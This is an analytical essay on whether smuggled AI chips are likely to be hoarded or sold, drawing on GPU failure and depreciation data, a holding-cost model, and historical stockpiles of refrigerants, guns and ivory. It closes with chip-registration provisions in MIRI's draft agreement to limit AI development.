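Most of the evidence fits a market with very few servers, where sellers charge whatever they can get. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300s were out of stock and that buyers who needed a server immediately would have to take an H200, H100 or A100. Yet about a week earlier, other reporters had found B300s openly on offer. Both accounts can be true if many dealers advertise servers they would still have to find. A dealer with a secret reserve might also claim to be out of stock, so the resellers' statements don't settle whether servers are scarce or being held back.

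The September prices are better evidence. A server already in Shenzhen was worth over 15 million yuan, while one due in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million. Owners who trusted their suppliers therefore had a strong reason to sell spare servers at once and order replacements at the lower price. But many owners, with good reason, did not trust their suppliers, and those who waited until late November could have sold for about a third more than in September. Some traders may well have held servers for a few weeks, but these reports show no sign of anyone storing chips for years.

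All the stocks that reporters and middlemen describe were for sale. The owner near Futian wanted a larger order, the warehouses in Hong Kong were open to customers, and the reseller with servers in Malaysia was looking for buyers. The price rise also has several other explanations, including the crackdown in the first half of the year, bulk buying by large companies and the new limits on renting abroad.

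Prices alone cannot rule out hoarding, however. If a trader had secretly stored 500 servers in April, spot prices would also have risen. Warehouse records could separate the two explanations by showing how long each server was stored before it was sold. Nobody has published such records for Shenzhen or Hong Kong, but in the few deals that traders have described, the servers were sold soon after they arrived.

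## When holding chips pays better than selling them

The owner of a smuggled server can sell it, run it or store it. Storing it pays only if its price rises by more than the owner loses in the meantime. Falling prices, interest and the risk of seizure cost the owner much more than breakage does.

### Failure in use and in storage

The most useful records come from computing centres that note when they replace a chip. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, an American research supercomputer. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, which is about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. With only two replacements, the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were busy only about half the time.

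The higher failure rates in circulation often count interruptions to training rather than permanent chip failures. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces a widely repeated rate of 9% a year to Meta's training of Llama 3, where chip and memory faults interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Many memory faults clear after a restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight chips to a server, that is roughly one interruption per chip every ten years.

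A design fault can make GPUs fail much more often. Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had GPU boards with failing resistors, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). The cleaned data in *SSH-Net* (2026) contain 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or 22% over the machine's life and 3% to 4% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing power is lost each year because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That average presumably covers only the GPUs that failed, since nearly four-fifths have no recorded failure.

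Smuggled chips probably do worse than any of these rates suggest, because their owners can't return failed parts to the vendor. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM clusters with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of those faults needed repair by the vendor. The owner of a smuggled server has to find an independent repair shop or write the part off.

Unused chips deteriorate slowly. The chipmaker Texas Instruments concluded that its components can be stored for more than 15 years if they have metal leads, and for more than 10 if they connect through a grid of solder balls, as large processors do. DigiKey's *Testing Confirms that Component Reliability Remains With Proper Long-Term Storage* reports a later Texas Instruments result of over 21 years. These tests covered individual components in proper storage. A server also contains fans, power supplies, drives and batteries. Some of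 these may need replacing after a few years in a crate, but they are cheap and easy to buy.

A chip loses software support just as fast in storage as in use. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, its main programming toolkit, in August 2025, eight years after launch. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* then removed it from one version of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, but left it in an older version, so V100s still work with older software. NVIDIA's *Developer Tools & Techniques* gives ordinary drivers one year of support and long-term drivers three, so chips taken out of storage after support for their last driver ends would get no more security fixes. On the V100's timetable, the H100 would lose support around 2030.

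### The dispute over useful life

Cloud companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts. In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar argued that the chips are useful for only one to three years. He relied partly on an unnamed Google architect's estimate that a heavily used GPU lasts one to two years, or three at most. The investor Michael Burry made a similar argument about the accounting and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

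The physical part of this argument has not held up. Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, as the blogger Sean Goedecke notes. Zeoli found that large clouds withdrew older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure. In August 2026 CoreWeave announced a new contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the model's launch. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, contrasted the contract with Burry's claim.

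The economic part is stronger. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up from December 2025, Kshirsagar pointed out that newer chips do more work per watt, so a data centre that cannot get more electricity may earn more by replacing working chips. He also expected each new generation to flood the second-hand market with older chips, and took that month's rents, $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, as a sign that owners were barely covering their running costs. That looks too gloomy, since Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour. A shortage then pushed rents up. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* even gives limited power as a reason old chips remain profitable, presumably because buildings that cannot house the newest racks can still run them. It is still unknown how a real glut would affect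 old chips.

For somebody storing chips, the resale price matters more than the number of years either side gives. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster from second-hand V100s and recorded the prices of second-hand chips. A V100 that sold for $10,000 in 2018 was worth $60 in March 2026, and a 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Their prices fell by an average of about 48% and 27% a year, respectively, and both chips lost value faster as they aged.

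We would expect a decline of roughly that size from technical progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew by 68.7% a year and their launch price by 22.7%. A dollar therefore buys about 37% more speed each year (1.687 ÷ 1.227), so an old chip's price has to fall by about 27% a year for it to remain as good a deal as a new one.

### When old chips gained value

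Prices stopped following this pattern in late 2025. One-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

In early September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent on Ornn's index, 22% more than a month before, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price depends a good deal on who measures it. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

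Newer chips gained more. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and on 24-month contracts 14%. Customers seem to have expected the shortage to ease, because they raised their offers for 24-month contracts by only half as much as for spot rentals. This weakens the case for storing chips for two years.

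Resale prices rose less than rents. Barkr, which tracks the second-hand market, compares prices for the same models over time. Its index rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026, or about 11% a year. With interest at 10% and storage at 2%, an owner who stored a typical chip would still have lost a little. Some owners would have lost a lot. Cao and colleagues paid $170 for V100s in July 2024, and less than two years later these were worth about $60.

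Judging by dealers' quotes, holding B300 servers in China from April to late November 2026 would have been far more profitable than selling them in April, but nobody could have counted on that price rise at the time.

### The holding condition

Suppose a chip would sell for 1 today. An owner who sells it and invests the money at interest rate *r* has 1 + *r* after a year. An owner who keeps the chip gives up that sum and pays a storage cost *c*, so keeping it must bring in at least 1 + *r* + *c* to match selling today.

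The stored chip may break, with probability *d*, or the authorities may seize it, with probability *h*. If neither happens, the owner can sell it for 1 + *g*, where *g* is the change in price over the year. Holding therefore pays on average if

(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)(1 + *g*) > 1 + *r* + *c*

This example uses invented values of *d* = 5%, *h* = 15%, *r* = 10% and *c* = 2%, though a 5% failure rate is on the cautious side of the measurements. The chip has a 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 chance of still being there and working, so its price has to rise by about 39% (1.12 ÷ 0.8075 = 1.387). Without the risk of seizure, a rise of 18% would be enough.

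Few owners would expect such a rise in an ordinary year, but they might bet on a shortage. Suppose the price falls by 30% in an ordinary year, close to the A100's average decline, and rises to five times today's level in a shortage. If *q* is the chance of a shortage within the year, the expected price is 0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 0.7 + 4.3*q*, times today's level. This multiple exceeds 1.387 when *q* is above about 16%.

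The result varies widely with the holder's circumstances. The inputs in this table are again illustrations:

| Holder | Failure | Seizure | Interest | Storage | Price rise needed | Chance of shortage needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful owner with cheap credit | 1% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| Smuggler in the example | 5% | 15% | 10% | 2% | 39% | 16% |
| Smuggler who borrows at 30% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 2% | 63% | 22% |
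| Smuggler during an active search | 5% | 40% | 10% | 2% | 96% | 29% |

The size of the price jump matters even more. If a shortage only doubled the price, the smuggler in the example would need the shortage to be about 53% likely for holding to be more profitable than selling. A fivefold rise is easier to imagine from a normal price than from the late-2026 quotes in Shenzhen, which were already several times the American price. Someone who bought at $3 million would need buyers willing to pay $15 million for the same server.

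The condition also leaves out fines and prison. If getting caught cost the smuggler twice the chip's value on top of losing the chip, he or she would need a price rise of 76% instead of 39%. Only the added risk of holding the chip for another year counts here, because the owner has already taken the risk of buying it.

Holding chips can be profitable on average and still lose money more often than not. If the chance of a shortage is 20% each year, the smuggler should hold this year and, by the same calculation, next year too. But there is a 51% chance (0.8³) of no shortage in three years. By then the price would have fallen to 34% of its original level, and the smuggler would expect to have about 53% of the chips left. The stock would be worth 18% of its original value, which would probably bankrupt a smuggler who had borrowed to buy it.

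Long waits are therefore hard to justify, even when a shortage is certain. Suppose the smuggler knows that a shortage will multiply the price by five in year three. After two ordinary years at −30%, the price would reach only 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.45 times today's, but it would have to reach 1.387³, or about 2.67 times, to cover three years of carrying costs and losses. The lawful owner in the table could wait four years for the same shortage, but not five.

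Owners also have to guess *g*. BCG notes that no forward market exists for the resale value of chips, so even banks that accept chips as collateral must guess how fast they will depreciate. Black-market forward contracts are too unreliable to help a smuggler much.

### Hotelling's rule and gradual release

The holding condition explains why somebody might keep a chip, but not why they would sell a stockpile gradually. The usual explanation comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who studied mines and oil wells in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931).

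A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground. If owners expect the price to rise faster than the interest rate, they wait. Less ore reaches the market, so today's price goes up and waiting becomes less attractive. If they expect a slower rise, they sell now and today's price goes down. This continues until the price, net of extraction costs, is expected to rise at exactly the interest rate. Owners then do not mind whether they sell now or later, and some ore is sold in each period. For chips, the full carrying cost, which includes breakage and seizure, replaces the interest rate.

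A two-period example with invented numbers shows how this works. Several sellers hold 60 units between them and no new units arrive. In each period the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, and carrying a unit from the first period to the second costs 25% of its value. Competing sellers keep shifting units until the second price is 1.25 times the first:

100 − *q₂* = 1.25 × (100 − *q₁*), with *q₁* + *q₂* = 60

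The solution is 37.8 units in the first period and 22.2 in the second, at prices of 62.2 and 77.8.

When a single seller owns the whole stock, each extra unit sold brings in its own price but lowers the price of all the others, so it adds only 100 − 2*q* to the seller's income. The seller therefore divides sales so that this added income, rather than the price, is 25% higher later, which means selling 32.2 units now and 27.8 later. This seller holds back more than competing sellers would, which raises the first price to 67.8. In this example, the single seller's total income, with later sales discounted at 25%, is only about 1.5% higher than that of the competing sellers.

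Now suppose everyone knows that a shortage is coming and will raise the second-period price to 200 minus the quantity sold.

| Case | Units sold first | Units sold later | First price | Later price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing sellers | 37.8 | 22.2 | 62.2 | 77.8 |
| Single seller | 32.2 | 27.8 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| Competing sellers, shortage ahead | 0 | 60 | – | 140 |
| Single seller, shortage ahead | 10 | 50 | 90 | 150 |

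Competing sellers hold back all 60 units in the first period. Even if all 60 are sold later, they fetch 140 each, and nobody in the first period will pay more than 100. Since 140 is more than 1.25 × 100, they have no reason to sell early. The single seller, however, releases 10 units in the first period, because selling all 60 during the shortage would push the price down. A hoard held by many small traders could therefore disappear from the market more completely than the same hoard held by one trader.

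If the shortage is not certain, competing sellers hedge. At a 20% chance of shortage, they sell about 29 units in the first period and keep 31. They hold back everything only when the chance reaches 85%. This threshold is much higher than the 16% in the earlier calculation, partly because these sellers hold so much stock that their own later sales lower the price they are waiting for. A small owner can ignore this effect.

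Chips differ from ore because factories keep making more of them. Later theories of storage, which cover goods such as grain that farmers harvest every year, therefore fit chips better. Angus Deaton and Guy Laroque, in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices* (1992), modelled traders who store a crop only when they expect its price to rise by more than the cost of storage. These traders carry some of the crop over in plentiful years but sell everything when supplies are tight. With no stocks left, the next bad harvest causes a sharp jump in price. The same reasoning suggests that speculators would hold few or no chips while new ones keep getting better and cheaper, and would start to build stocks when they see a cut in supply coming.

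Holbrook Working's *The Theory of Price of Storage* (1949) explains why firms keep stocks even when prices are expected to fall. A mill that runs out of wheat has to stop, so a reserve is worth more to the miller than its resale price. Economists call the benefit of having stock on hand a convenience yield. The convenience yield explains a cloud company's spare servers and Huawei's reserve of dies better than speculation does.

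Ore and grain are also used up, while a chip sold this year still works next year. The two-period example ignores this. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Ronald Coase argued that the seller of a durable good competes with its own future sales. A buyer who knows that a trader has 5,000 more servers in a warehouse has good reason to wait for a lower price, so the trader would do better to keep the stock secret, even from customers.

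### Storing a chip or renting it out

A stored chip earns nothing. Zeoli estimates that an H100 rented at $2.35 an hour for 70% of the time brings in about $12,000 a year after running costs. Cao and colleagues put the second-hand price of an H100 at about $18,500 in March 2026. A year's net rent is about 65% of that price, although it must also cover the chip's share of the server and network.

Expecting a shortage is a good reason to own chips, but not to leave them in a crate, since a rented chip gains just as much from a rise in price. Storage beats renting only if it makes the chip much more likely to survive the year. Let *s* be the chance that a stored chip is still there and working, *u* the same chance for a chip in use, and *y* the year's net rent as a share of today's price. Leaving aside the small storage fee, storing is better if

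(*s* − *u*)(1 + *g*) > *y*

For a lawful owner, wear might make *s* and *u* differ by a percentage point or two, and no plausible price rise would make up for 65% in lost rent.

A smuggler may face a larger difference, because a running cluster is easier to find. A thousand H100 servers draw about 10 megawatts, and they need cooling, staff and customers. If running the chips raises the yearly chance of seizure from 15% to 40%, and 5% break in either case, *s* is 0.81 and *u* is 0.57. The price would then have to reach about 2.7 times its present level before storing paid better than renting. These seizure rates are invented, but even with such a large gap between them, renting pays better in most years.

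Running smuggled chips inside China seems to add little risk, since American agents cannot seize them there. Storing them makes more sense in a third country, where an inspector might visit, though the owner could also move or sell them.

Black-market prices make selling somewhat more attractive. A year's rent for a B300 server in the United States is at most a sixth of the server's late-2026 asking price in Shenzhen. Unless rents in China are much higher, an owner who doubts that the price will last would do better to sell the server than to run or store it.

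### Selling a large stock

A big sale is easier to notice than a small one because more middlemen hear about it. This gives a smuggler a reason to sell gradually besides keeping the price up.

The need to avoid attention also limits how much of a hoard a trader can sell at shortage prices. Suppose, for illustration, that a trader can sell 100 servers a month without being noticed. A stock of 5,000 would take just over four years to sell. If the shortage lasted one year, the trader would sell 1,200 servers at the high price and have 3,800 left. The trader could start selling before the shortage, but then most of the chips would go at ordinary prices. Past a certain size, additional servers add more risk than profit. If the same stock were split among a thousand traders, each could sell its five servers within weeks.

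A change of policy in Washington or Beijing could hurt both large and small holders. If Chinese buyers could order B300s legally at the American price, the late-2026 quotes would have to fall by about 80%. If such a change is 20% likely within the year, a shortage must be about 18% likely, rather than the earlier 16%, for holding to pay the smuggler better than selling.

The increase looks small because the possible fivefold gain makes up most of the average. But the two risks are linked, since a government that opens legal sales also makes a shortage for Chinese buyers less likely. A licence that expires unless the manufacturer renews it would be a more direct threat, because it could make a stored chip worthless.

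### Holders who could still prefer to wait

A government, or a company with government protection, has the lowest costs for holding chips. It can borrow cheaply and need not fear seizure at home, and it may value a reserve for its own use far above the resale price. It could reasonably keep chips for several years, but it would probably use them in a crisis or give them to favoured domestic firms, and would have little reason to sell to the highest bidder.

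Holding chips for a few months costs much less in interest and carries much less risk than holding them for a year, and a trader who hears of new controls or a military build-up near Taiwan may have good reason to stop selling for a while. The trader needs only some unsold servers when the news arrives, not a hidden stockpile.

Some owners, such as data centres that lost their Chinese customers because of the November 2026 rule, have no good use for their chips. If they cannot find other customers, they lose no rent by holding the chips. But American customers are looking for capacity, so presumably most of these owners can rent out their servers or sell them lawfully, and only those with something to hide would be left with idle chips for long.

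Retired chips are cheap to hoard, because a data centre that needs its electricity for newer chips gives up little by storing its A100s. An A100 costs $1,900 and has a third of an H100's speed, which works out to about $6,000 per H100e, compared with $18,500 for a second-hand H100. A100s use more electricity than H100s for the same work, and their software support will end sooner. But Cao and colleagues served a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on V100s, which are older still, so a stock of A100s could be useful for running models long after it stopped being competitive for training.

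Holding chips would appeal to many more owners if chip production stopped. Without better chips arriving every year, old ones would no longer lose 30% of their value in ordinary times. If the price otherwise stayed level, a 10% chance of a fivefold rise would be enough for the smuggler in the example to hold.

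## What stockpiles of other banned goods show

People have often stockpiled goods before a ban they expected. Refrigerant gases and guns are the best-documented examples, and in both cases large legal stocks made later illegal supply harder to spot. Ivory stockpiling is less well documented, but economists have modelled in some detail how speculators might behave when they expect ivory to run out.

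### Refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners for decades before scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries to stop by 2010. Americans could keep using the gas they already had, and many needed it because some 90 million cars had air conditioners built for CFC-12, better known as Freon.

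By 1994, the price of Freon had risen from less than $1 a pound to $20 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. One garage had raised its price for refilling a car's air conditioner from $40 to over $100. Many users were stockpiling Freon, and the US government had persuaded the chemical company DuPont to keep producing it through 1995 instead of stopping a year early.

The government also taxed stockpiles. A federal tax on CFCs rose every January, and anyone then holding stock for sale owed the difference between the old and new rates. In 1995 the difference was $1 a pound. A 30-pound tank cost about $250 late that year, so the tax added about 12% of the gas's price to the yearly cost of holding it. Inventories still grew. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, a study for the US tax authority, put taxable stocks of ozone-depleting chemicals at 58.1 million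 pounds at the start of 1994, up 35% in a year, and at 62.3 million pounds a year later.

Estimates of the total American CFC stockpile around the time of the ban ranged from 90 to 150 million pounds. Chemical, car and packaging manufacturers held about 90% of it and had promised it to larger companies under long-term contracts. Small firms competed for the rest. Most of the stockpile was therefore reserved for known customers, much like Huawei's stock of dies, and relatively little was left for speculators.

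The American stock of CFC-12 lasted longer than expected. Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998) put it at about 50 million pounds at the start of 1997, after a year in which the price had briefly jumped from $9.50 to $20 a pound. Demand in the late 1990s was about 27 million pounds a year, so the stock should have run out in a little under two years. But CFC-12 was still on sale in May 2000, when a supplier quoted in Powell's *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?* (2000) called it "tight, not oversupplied". Recycling, better-sealed equipment and smuggling had helped stretch the supply. Another old refrigerant, R-502, was in surplus because supermarkets had replaced their equipment so quickly, so anyone who had hoarded it in the hope of a shortage would have been disappointed.

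Smuggling was very profitable. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a one-pound can that cost $1.50 in Mexico sold for as much as $18 in the United States. Mahoney (1999), in *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*, reports an estimate that smugglers brought in 15 to 30 million pounds in 1994 and 1995, and half as much in the next two years. Even the lower rate would have met roughly 15% to 30% of demand. Smuggled gas also hurt legitimate suppliers. DuPont saw CFCs selling in 1995 for less than they cost to make, and it produced less than its quota allowed.

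### New gas sold as recycled

Governments wanted people to recycle CFCs, so they treated used gas more leniently than new gas. The United States dropped its import quota for used CFCs in January 1994, and some importers began to label new gas as used. In Europe, a British company got a licence in 1995 to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a campaign group's history of the trade, calls that amount unfeasibly large, since Russia was still making new gas and gave companies no incentive to recover used gas.

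The German company Taifun told customers that its chemicals were recycled from German military stocks that did not exist. Over three years it had imported them from China: 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. CFC-12 cost about $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the European Union as recycled gas. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when the cylinders arrived with Chinese markings, and a laboratory found the contents too pure to have been used before. In 2001 a court gave Taifun's director a suspended sentence and a fine.

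American authorities began requiring proof of where used gas came from, and EPA advised buyers to ask for ownership documents and a laboratory analysis. Smugglers evaded both. One Chinese trader offered the Environmental Investigation Agency's undercover investigators fake recycling certificates, and another said some customers had the purity of new gas reduced so that it would look used. A broker in Singapore described how new CFCs were put into the cooling equipment of South African mines, removed soon afterwards and shipped to the United States as genuinely "used" gas. American officials then stopped licensing such imports from South Africa.

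Prosecutions probably did more than paperwork to curb the illegal trade in CFCs. Between 1998 and mid-2003, an American task force obtained convictions or guilty pleas from 119 defendants and seized 900 tonnes of CFCs.

The closest case to the chip scenario is a suspected CFC stockpile in Austria. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that Austrian companies were believed to have bought CFCs in 1994, when imports needed no licence, to ship them to other European Union countries once Austria joined in January 1995. If so, the companies stored a restricted good for buyers on the other side of a regulatory border. However, they had to wait a year at most and knew exactly when the border would open.

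### The second round: HFCs

Something similar happened in Europe with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Companies stockpiled them heavily in 2014, before European Union limits took effect in 2015. Prices rose sharply only as the much deeper cut of 2018 approached, and they peaked at six to thirteen times their 2015 level. The early stockpiles had presumably reduced the effect of the first cuts.

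This is the strongest historical evidence that storing a restricted good for years can be profitable. Even a sixfold rise over three years is a gain of about 82% a year, about twice the 39% that the smuggler in the earlier chip example needed. But the peak didn't last, and someone who bought in 2014 could not have known when it would come.

The United States is now making its own cuts to HFCs. The limit has been 60% of the historical baseline since 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029. Companies need allowances to produce or import the gas, and unused allowances expire at the end of the year, according to EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). Companies can therefore store gas for 2029 but cannot save allowances. Most allowance holders have let some of their allowances expire, so they do not seem to be buying every pound they can.

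### Assault weapons and large magazines

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns with military features ("assault weapons") and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The law exempted guns and magazines made before the ban. Americans then owned about 1.5 million assault weapons, and the gun industry estimated that 25 million large magazines were available.

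Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, tracked prices and production. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become valuable, and some prices rose by more than 50% during 1994. Manufacturers responded by making over twice their usual number that year. In 1995 the average price of an assault rifle was almost a third above its 1993 level, but by 1996 it had fallen back to that level. Factories had made enough rifles before the ban took effect to satisfy the speculators, and buyers could soon get legal rifles that lacked only a few of the banned features.

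Handgun magazines were a better investment. After inflation, distributors' advertised prices rose nearly 50% from 1993 to 1994 and another 56% in 1995, more than doubling in two years. In 1998 they were still nearly 80% above their 1993 level, but most of that gain went to people who bought early. Someone who bought in 1994, when the ban was already big news, and sold in 1998 gained only 22%, or about 5% a year.

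Koper and colleagues had worried that speculators would sell their surplus assault weapons through undocumented second-hand markets, where criminals could buy them more easily. In the chip scenario, disappointed investors would similarly sell to the buyers a ban was meant to exclude. This does not seem to have happened with assault weapons on a large scale. In the cities they studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% after the ban. But criminals kept using other guns with large magazines at least as often as before, probably because the exempt stock was huge.

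That stock also kept growing. Importers could bring in foreign magazines that they certified as made before the ban, and 4.8 million arrived between 1994 and 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999. The authorities had approved 47.2 million for import, nearly twice the estimated American stock in 1995, though some importers may have asked for more than they had so that they could import more later. New magazines had to carry serial numbers, but officials could hardly tell when an imported magazine was made, so nobody knows how many of the 4.8 million were made before the ban.

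Congress considered requiring owners to register later sales of the exempt guns but dropped the idea to win votes. The exempt magazines lasted all ten years of the ban. The whole ban expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

### Ivory and other wildlife goods

Elephants are a special case because expecting them to disappear can help make them disappear. *Elephants* (Kremer and Morcom, 2000) shows how, using a model of goods that people can store but that come from a wild population anyone can hunt.

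Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trader can sell a tusk for $100 today. If everyone expects elephants to survive, the price stays around $100 and storing tusks loses money. If everyone expects them to die out within five years and the price to reach $300, a stored tusk is worth about $186 today at 10% interest. Traders will then pay poachers far more than $100, so poachers kill more elephants and the expectation comes true. The same elephant population can therefore survive or die out, depending on what people believe.

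A government can break the cycle by promising harsh action against poachers if the population falls too low. If nobody would believe that promise, Kremer and Morcom suggest that the government stockpile ivory and threaten to sell it when elephants become scarce. Speculators would then have less reason to store tusks, since a sale would push down the price just when they hoped to profit. In an earlier version of the paper, Kremer and Morcom (1996) note that private stockpiles could also prevent extinction.

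*Banking on Extinction* (Mason, Bulte and Horan, 2012) models a speculator who already owns a large stockpile of a wildlife product. The speculator can keep prices low enough to discourage poaching, or pay high prices for new supplies until the animals are gone and the stockpile is the only source left. Which plan is more profitable depends on the size of the stockpile and the wild population. For a species with a small population, such as the black rhino, extinction could be more profitable if the stockpile of horn is big enough.

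These models assume that traders are patient and well informed, and the evidence from real markets is much weaker. Ivory prices fell after countries banned international trade in 1989 and stepped up action against poachers, a fall that most economists had not predicted. Kremer and Morcom point out that the fall fits their model, because better protection meant more elephants, and so more ivory, in the long run. But the ban also reduced demand for ivory, which could have lowered the price even if speculators' expectations hadn't changed.

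Governments have disagreed about what to do with their ivory. Kenya burned about 105 tonnes in 2016, while four southern African countries sold about 100 tonnes to Chinese and Japanese buyers in 2008 with international approval. Neither Kenya nor the four sellers followed the proposal to hold ivory back as a threat.

### How chips compare

| | CFC-12 | Guns and magazines | Ivory | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
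| Does it become obsolete? | Slowly, as old equipment is scrapped | Hardly | Hardly | Quickly |
| Can officials tell old stock from new? | Seldom | Poorly, for imported magazines | Roughly, by radiocarbon dating | Yes by date of manufacture, poorly by date of purchase |
| Does it earn income while held? | No | No | No | Yes, if it is running |
| Are there substitutes? | Yes, but old equipment needs converting | Yes, nearly identical legal guns | Imperfect ones | Yes, and they keep improving |

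Obsolescence makes the biggest difference to a long-term hoarder. A cylinder of CFC-12 cooled a car just as well in 2000 as in 1995, whereas a second-hand A100 lost about 27% of its price a year. After three years at that rate, a chip would normally be worth 39% of its original price. To match the sixfold rise in HFC prices, a shortage would have to raise the chip's price to more than 15 times its normal level by then.

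The lost income matters almost as much. Nobody rents a cylinder of gas or a crate of magazines, so people who stockpiled them gave up only the interest on their money. Someone who stores an H100 for a year gives up rent worth about 65% of its second-hand price, unless the chip is too risky to switch on.

Substitutes limit how far prices can rise. Car owners paid high prices for CFC-12 because the new refrigerant did not work in an old air conditioner without a conversion. Chinese AI companies have a milder version of this problem, since much of their software is written for Nvidia chips. They can rewrite it for Huawei chips, and they have good reason to when a B300 server sells for $3 million. The longer a hoarder waits to sell, the more time these companies have to switch.

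TSMC and the memory makers also cannot expand output as quickly as gun makers, which doubled theirs within a year and wiped out most of the speculative profit. A rush to buy chips before a ban would therefore probably raise prices more, and add less to the stock, than the rush to buy guns did. Unlike poaching, however, a rush to buy chips does not destroy future supply, and the higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories.

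The proposal to deter speculators with a public stockpile fits chips fairly well. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong already work a little like one, though their release could lower the price of B300s less, because H200s are only a partial substitute.

These cases show most clearly that an exemption for old stock gives cover to new smuggling. Chips are easier to date than gas, since manufacturers record serial numbers and a model such as the B300 did not exist in 2023. But a serial number does not prove who owned a chip on a given day or where it was. If a new rule exempted every chip already in a Malaysian data centre, the operator could send 1,000 exempt chips to Shenzhen, buy 1,000 others of the same age through a front company and claim the exemption for those. An inspector could catch the swap only with a list of serial numbers made when the rule took effect, which is one argument for registering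 chips before any exemption begins.

The long storage times of these goods are a much poorer guide to chips. Magazines stayed useful throughout a ten-year ban, and refrigerant was still on sale more than four years after production stopped, but chips kept that long would normally lose most of their value. If production of new chips stopped, stored chips would hold their value longer, more like refrigerant.

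## Hidden chips under an agreement to limit AI

Hidden chips would matter most under an agreement to stop developing more powerful AI. Inspectors would watch every large declared cluster, so a single undeclared cluster of moderate size could break the limits. One of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods.

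### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, as well as further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations. These limits are well below current practice. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations.

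Members would have to keep every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centres would stay where they are, while clusters equivalent to fewer than about 1,000 H100s would move into shared facilities. Each government would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where possible, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not report chips as scrapped and then hide them.

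Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered banning production or destroying existing chips. Either would give other countries more time to react if a country broke the agreement, because that country would first have to build a chip industry. They chose monitored production because the chips can still do useful work, and because so few companies make them that tracking looks feasible. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join. If a country seemed to be stockpiling chips to use after leaving the agreement, the coalition could cap yearly chip production.

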